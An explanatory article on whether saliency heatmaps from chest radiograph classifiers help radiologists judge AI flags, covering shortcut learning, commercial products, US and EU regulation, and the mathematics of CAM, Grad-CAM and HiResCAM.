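# Saliency heatmaps as a check on AI findings in radiology

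## What a heatmap is and what a radiologist would check with it

A heatmap, in radiology, is a coloured overlay on a medical image that shows some regions as more important to an AI output than others. For example, software might process a chest radiograph (a chest X-ray) before the radiologist opens it and report a lung nodule, a small rounded spot that may be an early cancer or an old scar. The software displays a score of 0.81 next to the word "nodule" and a patch of colour over the lower left lung, red in the middle and fading to blue. The radiologist, who signs the report and is responsible for it, has to accept or reject the finding. A wrong decision may send a healthy person for a CT scan or leave a cancer to grow.

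*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) presented an early example of almost exactly this display, with a neural network that returned a probability together with a heatmap. One of its sample images came from a patient with a nodule in the left lower lobe, which the network classified correctly and the heatmap highlighted. The colour looks like a reason for the score, but how far a radiologist can treat it as one depends on how the software arrives at the score.

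### From radiograph to flag

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a number for each finding on a fixed list. Many classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of small filters. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to larger patterns.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network that works in a typical way. It takes a radiograph reduced to 320 by 320 pixels and turns it into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, each measuring how strongly a learned pattern is present around that spot. The network averages each of the 1,024 numbers across all 100 cells, then computes a weighted sum of the averages, using a separate set of learned weights for each finding. A final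 function converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the model's confidence that the finding is present. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports the finding as present, which is called a flag. Chapagai and colleagues set each threshold where it best balanced missed findings against false ones on a separate set of images.

The averaging step is the one to notice. Before it, the network holds a hundred descriptions of a hundred places. After it, there is one description of the whole image, and the places are gone. (The places were coarse anyway. On a standard film 35 cm wide a cell is about 3.5 cm across, and radiologists call a spot of more than 3 cm a mass, so a single cell is wider than any nodule.)

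The training labels also lack location. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, assembled 108,948 chest radiographs from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and used text-mining software to extract eight disease names from the written reports. If a report mentioned a nodule with no sign of negation or doubt, the image got the label "nodule", with no record of which lung it was in. These are called image-level labels. Drawing a box around every finding, as people do for datasets of ordinary photographs, seemed impractical because untrained crowd workers cannot recognise the diseases. A radiologist drew boxes on 983 images, fewer than one in a hundred, mainly so that researchers could test localization. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained on an enlarged version of this collection.

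Training on image-level labels adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels. The model can use any pattern that improves the agreement, whether it lies in the lung or in the corner of the film. As a result, a reader who has a probability but no location cannot check the model against the image, as Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*. Saliency methods try to supply the location after training by assigning each image region a share in one of the model's outputs. Grad-CAM, the most used method in radiology, takes the grid from before the averaging and weights its patterns by their effect on the score.

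### Heatmaps and trained detectors

Some marks on a radiograph come instead from a system trained on locations that radiologists labelled. A "mark" here is any location cue on the reader's screen, whether a heatmap, contour, box or point. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) describes Chest-CAD, a product that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. The system learned from the locations of abnormalities that seventeen radiologists marked while reviewing 341,355 chest X-ray cases. On a new radiograph, it draws boxes around suspicious regions and assigns each to one of eight categories, such as lungs, bones or hardware.

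Chest-CAD is a detector trained to locate abnormalities, so each box it draws is a prediction that something is abnormal at that place in the patient. A saliency heatmap gives information about the model instead, by showing which pixels contributed to its score.

The difference matters most when the mark is in the wrong place. If a detector draws a box around healthy lung, the prediction is wrong and the radiologist can reject it. If a heatmap highlights healthy lung, the radiologist can't tell from the display which of two things went wrong. The model may have used irrelevant evidence, which makes the flag suspect even if the patient has a nodule somewhere else. Or the saliency method may have described the model badly, in which case the flag may be sound.

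You also can't tell from a mark's shape how it was produced. Qiu converted saliency maps into boxes, by cutting each map at a threshold and drawing a rectangle, to compare them with radiologists' boxes. *Assessment of a deep-learning system for fracture detection in musculoskeletal radiographs* describes a network that computes a fracture probability for every pixel. The developers could have shown these probabilities as a coloured overlay, which would have looked much like a saliency map, but they chose boxes because physicians found them more useful.

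### How often a flag is wrong

An invented example fixes the vocabulary. Software processes 1,000 chest radiographs, of which 50 contain a nodule.

| | Nodule | No nodule | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 95 flags without a nodule are false positives, and the 10 nodules without a flag are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of real nodules that get a flag, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of nodule-free radiographs that get no flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Even at these rates, only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, about 30%, because there are so many more radiographs without nodules that a 10% error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones.

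Real classifiers can do worse than this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a pneumonia network on NIH images and set the threshold for 95% sensitivity. On new NIH images, where 1.2% of radiographs carried a pneumonia label, 1.5% of flags were right. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did, the same network was right in 40% of its flags, although its specificity was slightly lower there. In the experiments of Chapagai and colleagues, with two models and images from three sites, between 47% and 66% of flags were false positives. So a radiologist who receives flags needs some way of discarding bad ones. (If the software draws maps only for flags, they can do nothing for the ten missed nodules.)

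Papers throughout this literature also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two radiographs with nodules score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC ignores the threshold, so it can miss a large drop in sensitivity at the threshold a model actually uses. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one of their models from NIH images to images from Stanford, it still ranked pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC above 0.82, but its sensitivity at the old threshold fell from 42% to under 1%.

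### Why people wanted heatmaps

It was reasonable to want heatmaps, because nobody can tell why a network reached a finding by looking at its parameters. The network of Zech and colleagues has 6,963,081 of them. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes two dangers of this opacity: clinicians may distrust a good tool and not use it, or they may overtrust a bad one.

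There was also strong evidence that classifiers reach correct answers for the wrong reasons. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital a radiograph came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two, but only 0.815 on images from a third. A pattern other than the disease itself that predicts the label is called a shortcut.

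Heatmaps helped to show which parts of a radiograph the network used to identify the hospital. They were strongest at the corners of the image, and on individual radiographs they highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. This is probably the best example so far of heatmaps being useful in radiology. But the token stood out only after the researchers had rescaled the maps to show the most influential regions. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in the network's grid were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so a reader who saw the one hot spot would have missed how widely the evidence was spread.

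Recent models still rely on shortcuts. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs, trained networks on the rest of the image, and still got an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to otherwise clear radiographs and ran recent models on the edited images. Scores rose for diseases they had not added. With one large model, Ark+, adding an artificial lung mass raised the typical score for every other tested finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

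The last reason is that the radiologist signs the report and is responsible for what it says. If a junior colleague reports a nodule, the radiologist can ask where it is, and the colleague can point to it. Software that returns only a score, such as 0.81, doesn't show the location, and a heatmap appears to. Some practices adopted heatmaps for this reason. Harvard Catalyst reported that clinics already used saliency maps for quality assurance. It also quoted a warning from Rajpurkar, who had by then helped to lead the 2022 benchmark CheXlocalize, that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

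### The check as an argument

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment with readers of bone radiographs, gives the purpose of its maps in so many words: the participant can determine whether the AI's output relates to the appropriate area of the image or to one that the participant considers wrong or irrelevant. Spelled out for the nodule, the reasoning goes like this:

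1. The heatmap shows which part of the radiograph produced the score (in the usual shorthand, "where the model looked").
2. The radiologist can tell whether that part is a right place for the finding.
3. A flag that comes from a right place is more likely to be true than a flag that comes from a wrong one.

If all three hold, a well-placed map should raise the radiologist's trust in the flag and a badly placed map should lower it.

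A heatmap can sometimes help a radiologist spot a false finding. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) shows a radiograph on which a model wrongly reported a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube, so tubes are common on the radiographs that models learn the condition from. Four explanation methods all highlighted the tube. A radiologist who sees the colour run along a tube has good reason to dismiss the finding.

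A sample image from Rajpurkar and colleagues shows a patient who had both a pneumothorax and a chest tube. In the caption, a practising radiologist credits the model with detecting the abnormal lung. That may be right, but the tube goes in on the same side as the collapsed lung, so a coarse warm patch there could reflect either the lung or the tube.

A false nodule finding is even harder to check with a heatmap. If the AI has mistaken a nipple shadow, or a blood vessel seen end-on, for a nodule, the map will highlight that spot, which lies inside the lung, where nodules occur. The map can still help by showing the radiologist where to look, and a close look may reveal the mistake. That would be interrogation, meaning an active test of the AI finding against the image and other knowledge, with a real chance of rejecting it. But a plain arrow would work just as well for that purpose. A heatmap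 is supposed to also provide evidence about the model, which it can do only if the three premises are true.

How much such evidence is worth can be worked out from the 135 flags above. Say the map lies in a plausible place for 36 of the 40 right flags. If it also does so for 76 of the 95 wrong ones, a radiologist who accepts only flags with plausible maps ends up with 36 right out of 112, or 32% instead of 30%, and has thrown away four real nodules. If only 19 of the wrong flags have plausible maps, the result is 36 out of 55, or 65%. In general,

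odds that a flag is right, given a plausible map = odds before seeing the map × (share of right flags with plausible maps ÷ share of wrong flags with plausible maps).

In the first case, the fraction in brackets is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, which is barely above 1, so the map provides almost no evidence, however good it looks. In the second case, the fraction is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5.

The check therefore breaks up into four questions, which need different experiments and can have different answers.

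- Does the map mark the right place? This is localization, how well a mark coincides with the place where radiologists see the finding. Researchers measure it against outlines or boxes that radiologists have drawn.
- Does the map reflect the model? This is faithfulness, how well the map shows the image evidence that actually changes the model's output. One can cover part of the image and see whether the score moves. Good localization does not settle the matter, since, as Qiu notes, a map can sit on the right anatomy for the wrong reason.
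- Does the map separate right flags from wrong ones? This is the fraction in the formula, and it takes maps of both kinds to estimate it. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and found that 95% matched the expected region of abnormality at least in part. All 100 came from correct classifications, so the figure cannot show whether the maps of wrong ones look any different.
- Do readers use the map that way? Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or its silence, against available evidence. A radiologist who would have dismissed a faint shadow may accept it because it glows red, or may pass over a real nodule because nothing on the film is coloured. No measurement on the maps alone can rule this out; someone has to put them in front of readers, include cases where the AI is wrong, and count what the readers decide.

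## What commercial products show and what regulators allow

Several companies sell chest radiograph software that marks its findings on the image. The 2022 benchmark CheXlocalize found that saliency maps located findings less well than radiologists did. It named Lunit, Annalise and Qure.ai as vendors that use localization methods. However, US rules bar marks from one type of product, and both Lunit and the maker of Annalise have products of that type.

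### A heatmap with a score

Lunit, a company in Seoul, makes INSIGHT CXR, a software product for chest radiographs. According to *Lunit INSIGHT CXR*, Sectra's listing in an online marketplace for imaging software, the product shows where it has detected lesions with a heatmap, a contour map or both. It also provides an abnormality score, which Sectra describes as reflecting the probability that the lesions exist, and a case report that summarises each finding. A hospital can keep the heatmap as a separate image or let the radiologist lay it over the original.

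In a one-page summary of version 4, Lunit (2025) lists twelve findings, including nodule, pneumothorax, rib and shoulder fractures, tuberculosis and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The location of a heatmap is a more useful check for some of these findings than for others. A map for a nodule can land in the wrong place, but a map for cardiomegaly will nearly always land on the heart and look plausible whether the heart is enlarged or normal. In the odds formula above, the cardiomegaly map therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.

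In the versions that Korean hospitals and screening centres used in 2020, the software drew a map only when the score passed 15%, which is a low threshold. If the score were a probability, a coloured patch with a score of 16% would mark a real lesion about one time in six, and a radiologist would be right to reject most such patches. Sectra says only that the score reflects the probability, so 16% may not mean a one-in-six chance. The threshold also makes two nearly equal films look quite different, because the software adds colour at 16% but not at 14%.

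Sectra's entry lists six benefits for the user. The first two, sorting out normal cases quickly and reading exams in order of priority, depend on the score and not on the map. Lunit says of the marks that the product "locates the most clinically significant abnormalities". That is a claim about the patient's chest, like one made for a detector, and not a claim that the map explains the score.

Someone still has to check Insight CXR's output. On its product page, the distributor Incepto gives the European risk class as IIa and warns against using the product alone to recommend medical care for diagnostic purposes.

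Version 4 also flags some films as normal, a result for which there can be no mark on the image, so a radiologist who doubts the flag can check only the film itself. Lunit describes two AI engines, one that detects abnormalities and one that flags normal films. If the first reports none of its target findings and the second gives a score below a threshold, the software flags the film as normal and can pre-fill a normal report. Films that pass only the first test seem to go into a middle group, which Lunit labels "less suspicious".

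How Lunit produces the map is less clear. In one sentence, Sectra uses both "heatmap", which suggests a saliency method, and "location information of detected lesions", which suggests a trained detector. The 2020 version ran on ResNet34, a standard 34-layer network, but developers can build either kind of system on it. A radiologist who has only these descriptions therefore can't know whether the mark explains the score or is itself a prediction of where a lesion is.

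### Outlines with region scores

Mammography software often marks findings without a heatmap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an unnamed commercial tool that researchers used in an eye-tracking experiment. The tool draws polygons around suspicious regions and scores each one from 0 to 100 for suspicion of malignancy. It displays only regions that score 10 or higher.

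The researchers published an example that shows how low that threshold is. A screening mammogram usually consists of four images, with each breast seen from above and at an angle. On a mammogram that three years of follow-up confirmed was normal, the tool drew three polygons, all of them false. Two were on the left breast, one in each view, and both scored 35. The third was on the right breast, in the view from above only, and scored 10. A threshold of 11 would have removed the third polygon and a threshold of 36 all three, but a higher threshold also hides real cancers with low scores.

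The radiologist can check the polygons without knowing how the tool produced them, because a real mass will usually show up in both views. By that test, the pair of polygons on the left breast was more convincing than the polygon on the right, but the pair was still wrong.

AuntMinnie does not explain how the tool finds its regions. The separate score for each region may indicate a trained detector, because the kind of classifier described earlier produces only one score per finding for the whole image. However, a developer could also score the regions of a saliency map.

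### Four device types in the United States

To sell most software of this kind in the United States, a company must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This procedure is called premarket notification, or 510(k) after the section of the law. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) lists four types of radiology software that go through it.

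The oldest type is computer-aided detection (CADe) software, which finds things for the radiologist to look at and which FDA calls a medical image analyzer. According to Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, the agency's January 2020 order on this type covered breast cancer on mammograms, lung nodules on radiographs and tooth decay on dental radiographs. Diagnostic software helps to judge a lesion that has already been found. In the wording reproduced on Mondaq, it aids "the characterization of lesions as suspicious for cancer", and the clinical user makes the decisions about diagnosis and treatment. A combined type does both, and Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software* quotes its definition as software that aids "detection, localization, and characterization" of fractures, lesions and other findings. The remaining type only sorts images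 by urgency.

| Device type | Regulation | Purpose | Location on the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical image analyzer | 892.2070 | Detect possible abnormalities | Shown to the reader |
| Diagnostic software | 892.2060 | Judge whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer | Concerns an identified lesion |
| Detection and diagnosis | 892.2090 | Detect, localize and characterize findings | Part of the stated purpose |
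| Triage and notification | 892.2080 | Bring urgent images forward | No marks allowed |

These definitions sort products by what they do for the reader, not by how the software computes a location, so "localization" could come from a saliency method or a trained detector. A recent clearance uses the same vocabulary. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that FDA cleared a detection product that "detects and localizes suspected thoracic abnormalities" and runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers first train on broad data and then adapt. We can't tell from that description whether developers trained the model on locations that people had marked.

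FDA defines radiological triage software strictly. The agency created the type in February 2018 for Viz.ai's ContaCT and added it to the code of regulations with *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). Software of this type notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image is waiting, but it "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location" in the image. It also removes no cases from the reading queue, and ordinary reading remains the default for every case. Under a slightly stricter entry in FDA's product database, the software provides no information from its image analysis other than triage and notification, which would rule out even a phrase such as "left lower lung."

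The order gives no explicit reason for banning marks on the image, but its list of risks suggests one. One of the five risks FDA identified is that clinicians use the triage output for primary interpretation or as an aid to diagnosis, which is outside its intended use. A coloured patch on the image would invite that use. The evidence FDA requires for triage software also wouldn't show what a radiologist does after seeing a patch in the wrong place. Makers have to show that the triage is effective, for example because clinicians get to the urgent images sooner, and report how accurately the algorithm classifies images.

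### The same vendor without marks

Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage* reproduces the summary of FDA's November 2021 clearance of Lunit's US triage product. The product covers two findings, pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), while version 4 of the full product covers twelve. For each radiograph, it sends the radiologist's worklist either the word "flag" or a blank. Lunit states that the product is not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image. When the software runs on the X-ray equipment, it also notifies the technologist which cases it prioritized, again without diagnostic information.

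Lunit tested its software on 1,708 radiographs from the NIH collection and from several institutions in India, 754 of them for pleural effusion and 954 for pneumothorax. The targets were an AUROC above 0.95 and a sensitivity and specificity above 80%. For pleural effusion, the software reached an AUROC of 0.969, with 89.9% sensitivity and 93.5% specificity. For pneumothorax, it reached 0.963, with 88.9% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity.

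These figures are good, but none of them measures whether the software located the pneumothorax correctly. A model that recognised a pneumothorax by the chest tube could do well on all three measures. The software would also raise many false flags in ordinary use. If 20 of 1,000 radiographs on a worklist show a pneumothorax, then at the reported rates the software flags about 18 of them and about 93 of the other 980, so only about 16% of the flags are right. None of these flags shows the radiologist where the suspected pneumothorax is.

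A flag without a mark on the image isn't obviously worse than one with a mark. A small pneumothorax can be a faint line near the top of the lung, and a mark pointing to it would save time. Without one, the radiologist has to search the whole film, as they would without AI. But leaving out the mark avoids the false reassurance that a mark in a plausible place can give. The flag alone may still incline the radiologist towards finding something.

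A technical limit does not explain the missing marks, since Lunit sells heatmaps elsewhere. According to a summary on Innolitics, the algorithm in one mammography triage tool also analyses suspicious regions of the breast, but the tool's approved use is to flag exams with at least one suspicious finding. The radiologist therefore gets a result for the whole exam, although the software evidently works with regions.

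Annalise, whose maker is now the Australian company Harrison.ai, is in a similar position. On 3 March 2026 FDA cleared Annalise Enterprise as triage software, so under that clearance US radiologists get no localization marks, although CheXlocalize had listed the vendor for its use of localization. A clearance of this type is therefore a poor guide to what the same vendor's customers see in Europe or Asia. Likewise, a European study in which readers used heatmaps doesn't show that an American hospital with the same company's software has them.

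### An attempt to loosen the US rules

In October 2025, before FDA granted that clearance, Harrison.ai had petitioned the agency to exempt some products of all four types from premarket notification. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company argued that manufacturers often cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance only for narrow tasks, because the US procedure is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing AI.

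Under the proposal, a maker could release a new triage product without notification only if it already had a clearance for triage software. For the three other types, a clearance for any one would be enough for all three. The maker would also have to follow a plan for monitoring products after sale, and FDA's existing special controls (the testing and labelling duties for each type) would still apply.

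By pooling those three types, the petition would have let a company with clearance for software that judges lesions on mammograms sell software that finds and marks nodules on chest radiographs. FDA would not have reviewed the new marks before radiologists saw them, even though a company's ability to build software that grades lesions is little evidence that it can build software that finds them.

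FDA denied a petition for a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency rejected the claim that detection, diagnosis and combined products are interchangeable, and doubted that holding one clearance shows competence in developing future devices. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists further reasons, including variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. FDA instead pointed companies to change control plans, in which a maker sets out future modifications in advance for the agency to review. By law, a petition of this kind counts as granted if FDA doesn't respond within 180 days, and FDA responded about three weeks before that deadline.

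Harrison.ai continues to argue its case in *Closing the AI innovation gap*, where it writes that 48 companies, organisations and individuals commented on the petition and broadly agreed that the gap between the United States and other jurisdictions harms patients. That may be true of detection in general. But American patients are worse off because their radiologists see fewer marks only if marks help, and neither side of the dispute offered evidence on whether they do.

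### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that came into force in August 2024, has no counterpart to the US ban on marks. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, and the law firm Taylor Wessing, in Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), concludes that AI medical devices remain in that group after this year's amendments. (IVDs are laboratory tests such as blood tests.)

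The EU AI Act's duties that bear on heatmaps are in its article on human oversight, reproduced in the EU's official online guide as the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, and disregard or override its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to interpret that output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. All of these duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

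The article doesn't require a heatmap or set a standard for one, though a heatmap seems a natural way to meet these duties and vendors will probably present it that way. On a plain reading, a provider could supply a map, explain in the manual how to read it, warn about over-reliance, and have a fair case for compliance without anyone measuring whether the map looks different when the flag is wrong. The duty on automation bias is weaker still because it concerns awareness, and radiologists who know they tend to over-rely on software can still do so.

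The duty on correct interpretation is more demanding. A radiologist probably can't interpret a coloured patch correctly without knowing whether a saliency method or a trained detector produced it. If regulators read the article as requiring this information, descriptions like those of Lunit's heatmap above would not be enough, and providers would have to disclose how they produce their marks.

The high-risk duties do not yet bind radiology products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products covered by EU product safety laws, including medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028.

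Even then, the duties will not apply to every product. They will cover a system already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market from the day the first unit of its type and model went on sale. A private clinic could therefore buy a new copy of a 2026 heatmap product in 2031, and the oversight article would not apply to it as long as the design had stayed the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so it will matter a good deal whether that includes public hospitals. It will also matter whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

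The EU may also narrow these duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit them on the grounds that other EU product law already gives equal or better protection, and the limits may cover the oversight article. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed revising the medical device rules. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) summarises the proposal as an effort to reduce the burden on manufacturers, and Taylor Wessing notes that it would make the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices.

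One relevant duty already applies, though the Omnibus has softened it. Providers and the hospitals that use their systems must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff, taking into account the staff's training and the setting in which they work. They no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and the amended article states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A hospital could sensibly explain to its radiologists what the coloured patch on their screens is, but only if the vendor has disclosed this.

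## How heatmaps are computed and what the mathematics guarantees

For one common type of network, the arithmetic behind a heatmap is short enough to do by hand. Before the software colours the map, the number in each cell is guaranteed to be exactly that cell's contribution to the score. But this guarantee covers less than a viewer might assume from the finished picture, and it does not hold for some other types of network.

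### From the score to the map

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network of this type. It computes 1,024 numbers for each cell of the grid, and the numbers in the same position across all cells form a channel. Each channel has one average and, for each finding, one weight. The class score for a finding is the weighted sum of these averages plus a constant called the bias. The final function turns this score into the model's confidence.

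Write A_k(u, v) for the value of channel k in the cell at row u and column v, w_k for that channel's weight, b for the bias and N for the number of cells. Then

class score = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/N) × Σ_(u,v) A_k(u, v).

The formula sums over cells first and channels second, but the order of two sums makes no difference. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swapped them. They combined the channels within each cell first,

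M(u, v) = Σ_k w_k × A_k(u, v),

and left the sum over cells until last. The grid of numbers M is the class activation map, or CAM. Putting it back into the first formula gives

sum of M over all cells = N × (class score − b).

Zhou and colleagues summed each channel instead of averaging it and set the bias to zero, so in their notation the map's values add up to the class score.

Grad-CAM reaches the same map by a route that also works for networks without the averaging step. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it in these steps:

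1. For every channel and cell, compute the gradient, which is how fast the class score would rise if that one value rose.
2. Average the gradients of each channel over the grid to get one weight per channel.
3. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the channels cell by cell.
4. Set negative cells to zero.

The software then scales the result so that its largest value is 1, stretches it to the size of the image and adds colour.

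In a network that averages its channels, raising one cell by 1 raises the channel's average by 1/N and the class score by w_k/N. The gradient is therefore w_k/N in every cell, and its average is also w_k/N. Step 3 gives M/N, and step 4 keeps the positive part. Scaling the map then removes the factor of 1/N. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs and found that the two computations differed by at most 0.000015, on maps with a peak of 31.25.

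### A grid of four cells

Take a grid of two by two cells and two channels, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map M | Grad-CAM, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 1 | |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | |

Both channels average 1, so the class score minus the bias is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The map's four cells sum to 1, which equals 4 × 0.25, so the identity holds. Grad-CAM sets the two negative cells to zero, and the reader sees one red corner.

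Dividing all the activations by ten changes the map to 0.2, 0, −0.05 and −0.05 and lowers the class score minus the bias to 0.025. After scaling to the maximum, the top left cell is again 1 and the others are 0, so the heatmap is identical even though the evidence is a tenth as strong.

### What the colours can tell a reader

Since the map is the score spread out over the grid, it can't serve as a second opinion on the score. A second radiologist forms a separate judgement and may make different mistakes, but the map comes from the same activations and weights as the score. Chapagai and colleagues call it a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence. If the network responds to a nipple shadow as it would to a nodule, the response both raises the score and reddens the map. The map does show where the evidence is, which the score doesn't. Location could in principle help separate correct flags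 from incorrect ones, though it hardly did in Chapagai and colleagues' data.

The scaling step also guarantees a hottest point in every map that isn't blank. If the class score is above the bias, the cells sum to more than zero, so at least one is positive, and the highest is shown in full red. A map can also have a red cell when the score is below the bias, because one cell can be positive even if many others are negative. The software can draw a map for every finding on its list, so the network of Chapagai and colleagues yields fourteen maps from one run on a radiograph. Most will have a red spot regardless of what the patient has.

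So the colour does not necessarily show how strong the evidence is. If the four-cell network has a bias of −1, the final function turns the class score in the table into 0.32. The result would be 0.82 if the activations were ten times as large and 0.27 if they were a tenth as large, but a reader would see the same red corner each time. A vendor can avoid this problem by using a fixed colour scale, or reduce it by drawing no map below some score, as Lunit did with its 15% threshold.

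A Grad-CAM map can highlight an object even when the network gives that object's class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for anyone to notice, until a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They counted this as robustness, which it is for someone who wants to find the dog, but a reader who saw only the map could not have known how low the probability of "boxer" was.

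Evidence against a finding also disappears from the heatmap. In the worked grid, if channel 2 in the bottom cells is raised from 2 to 4, the class score minus the bias drops to zero, because the evidence against the finding cancels the evidence for it. If channel 2 is raised to 6, the result is −0.25. The red corner does not change in either case. Similarly, a model that scores lung cancer might give a negative weight to calcium deposits typical of old scars, and the radiologist would never see that a deposit had counted against the finding.

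Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because photographs often contain several objects, and negative cells tend to belong to objects other than the target. When they left the negative values in, the error in locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%. This supports dropping them when the goal is to locate an object, but a radiologist checking a flag may want to know what counted against it. Reversing the sign of the gradients in the same method produces a map of the regions that lower the score, which a product could show next to the usual map.

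How software handles the negative cells can change the apparent size of a finding. Qiu applied a threshold to maps from a network of the same design and drew boxes around the areas that remained. The median box covered 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box with CAM and 2.8 times with Grad-CAM. By the derivation above, the two maps differ only in their negative cells, so the gap probably comes from how the software scales the maps. If it rescales the full range of the worked map, from −0.5 to 2, to a range from 0 to 1, the top right cell gets a value of 0.2 and some colour even though it contributed nothing.

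The overlay's smooth look also comes from the display. The grids in this field usually have about 7 to 14 cells a side, and a chest radiograph has some 2,000 pixels a side, so each cell covers a square of roughly 140 to 290 pixels a side. On a film 35 cm wide, that is 2.5 to 5 cm. The software interpolates between cell centres, which produces the soft fade from red to blue. Nothing in the network corresponds to this fade, although it looks like a measurement of how the evidence tails off. A finer grid is possible. Zhou and colleagues removed layers from one network to go from 7 cells a side to 14, and the new network located objects better but was slightly less accurate at naming them.

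### Networks without the averaging step

Some networks give each cell in a channel its own weight in the score instead of averaging the channel, so the same pattern can count for a lot in one place and for nothing in another. Grad-CAM still averages the gradients over the grid, which discards these differences, so its heatmap misrepresents how much each cell contributed to the score.

Suppose a channel is a two-by-two grid with the value 4 in the top left and bottom right cells, and the network gives the top left cell a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. The bottom right cell has no effect on the score. But Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by the average gradient, 0.25, so both cells appear equally red in the heatmap.

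*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified this flaw and proposed HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient. In the example, this gives 4 and 0. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM highlights only cells that raised the score for any convolutional network ending in a single layer of weights, and that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture for networks with the averaging step.

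Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured how severe this flaw can be. They built a network with a 14 by 14 grid of cells and permanently set all the weights from the bottom nine rows to zero, so the lowest 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. The trained network still had the right answer among its top five predictions for 87% of photographs, compared with 90% without this change. They then made 200 test pictures with one animal in the usable part of the image and another of the same species in those 54 rows. Grad-CAM highlighted the second animal too. The Euclidean norm of its map within those rows was about 22% of the norm of the whole map, compared with zero for HiResCAM.

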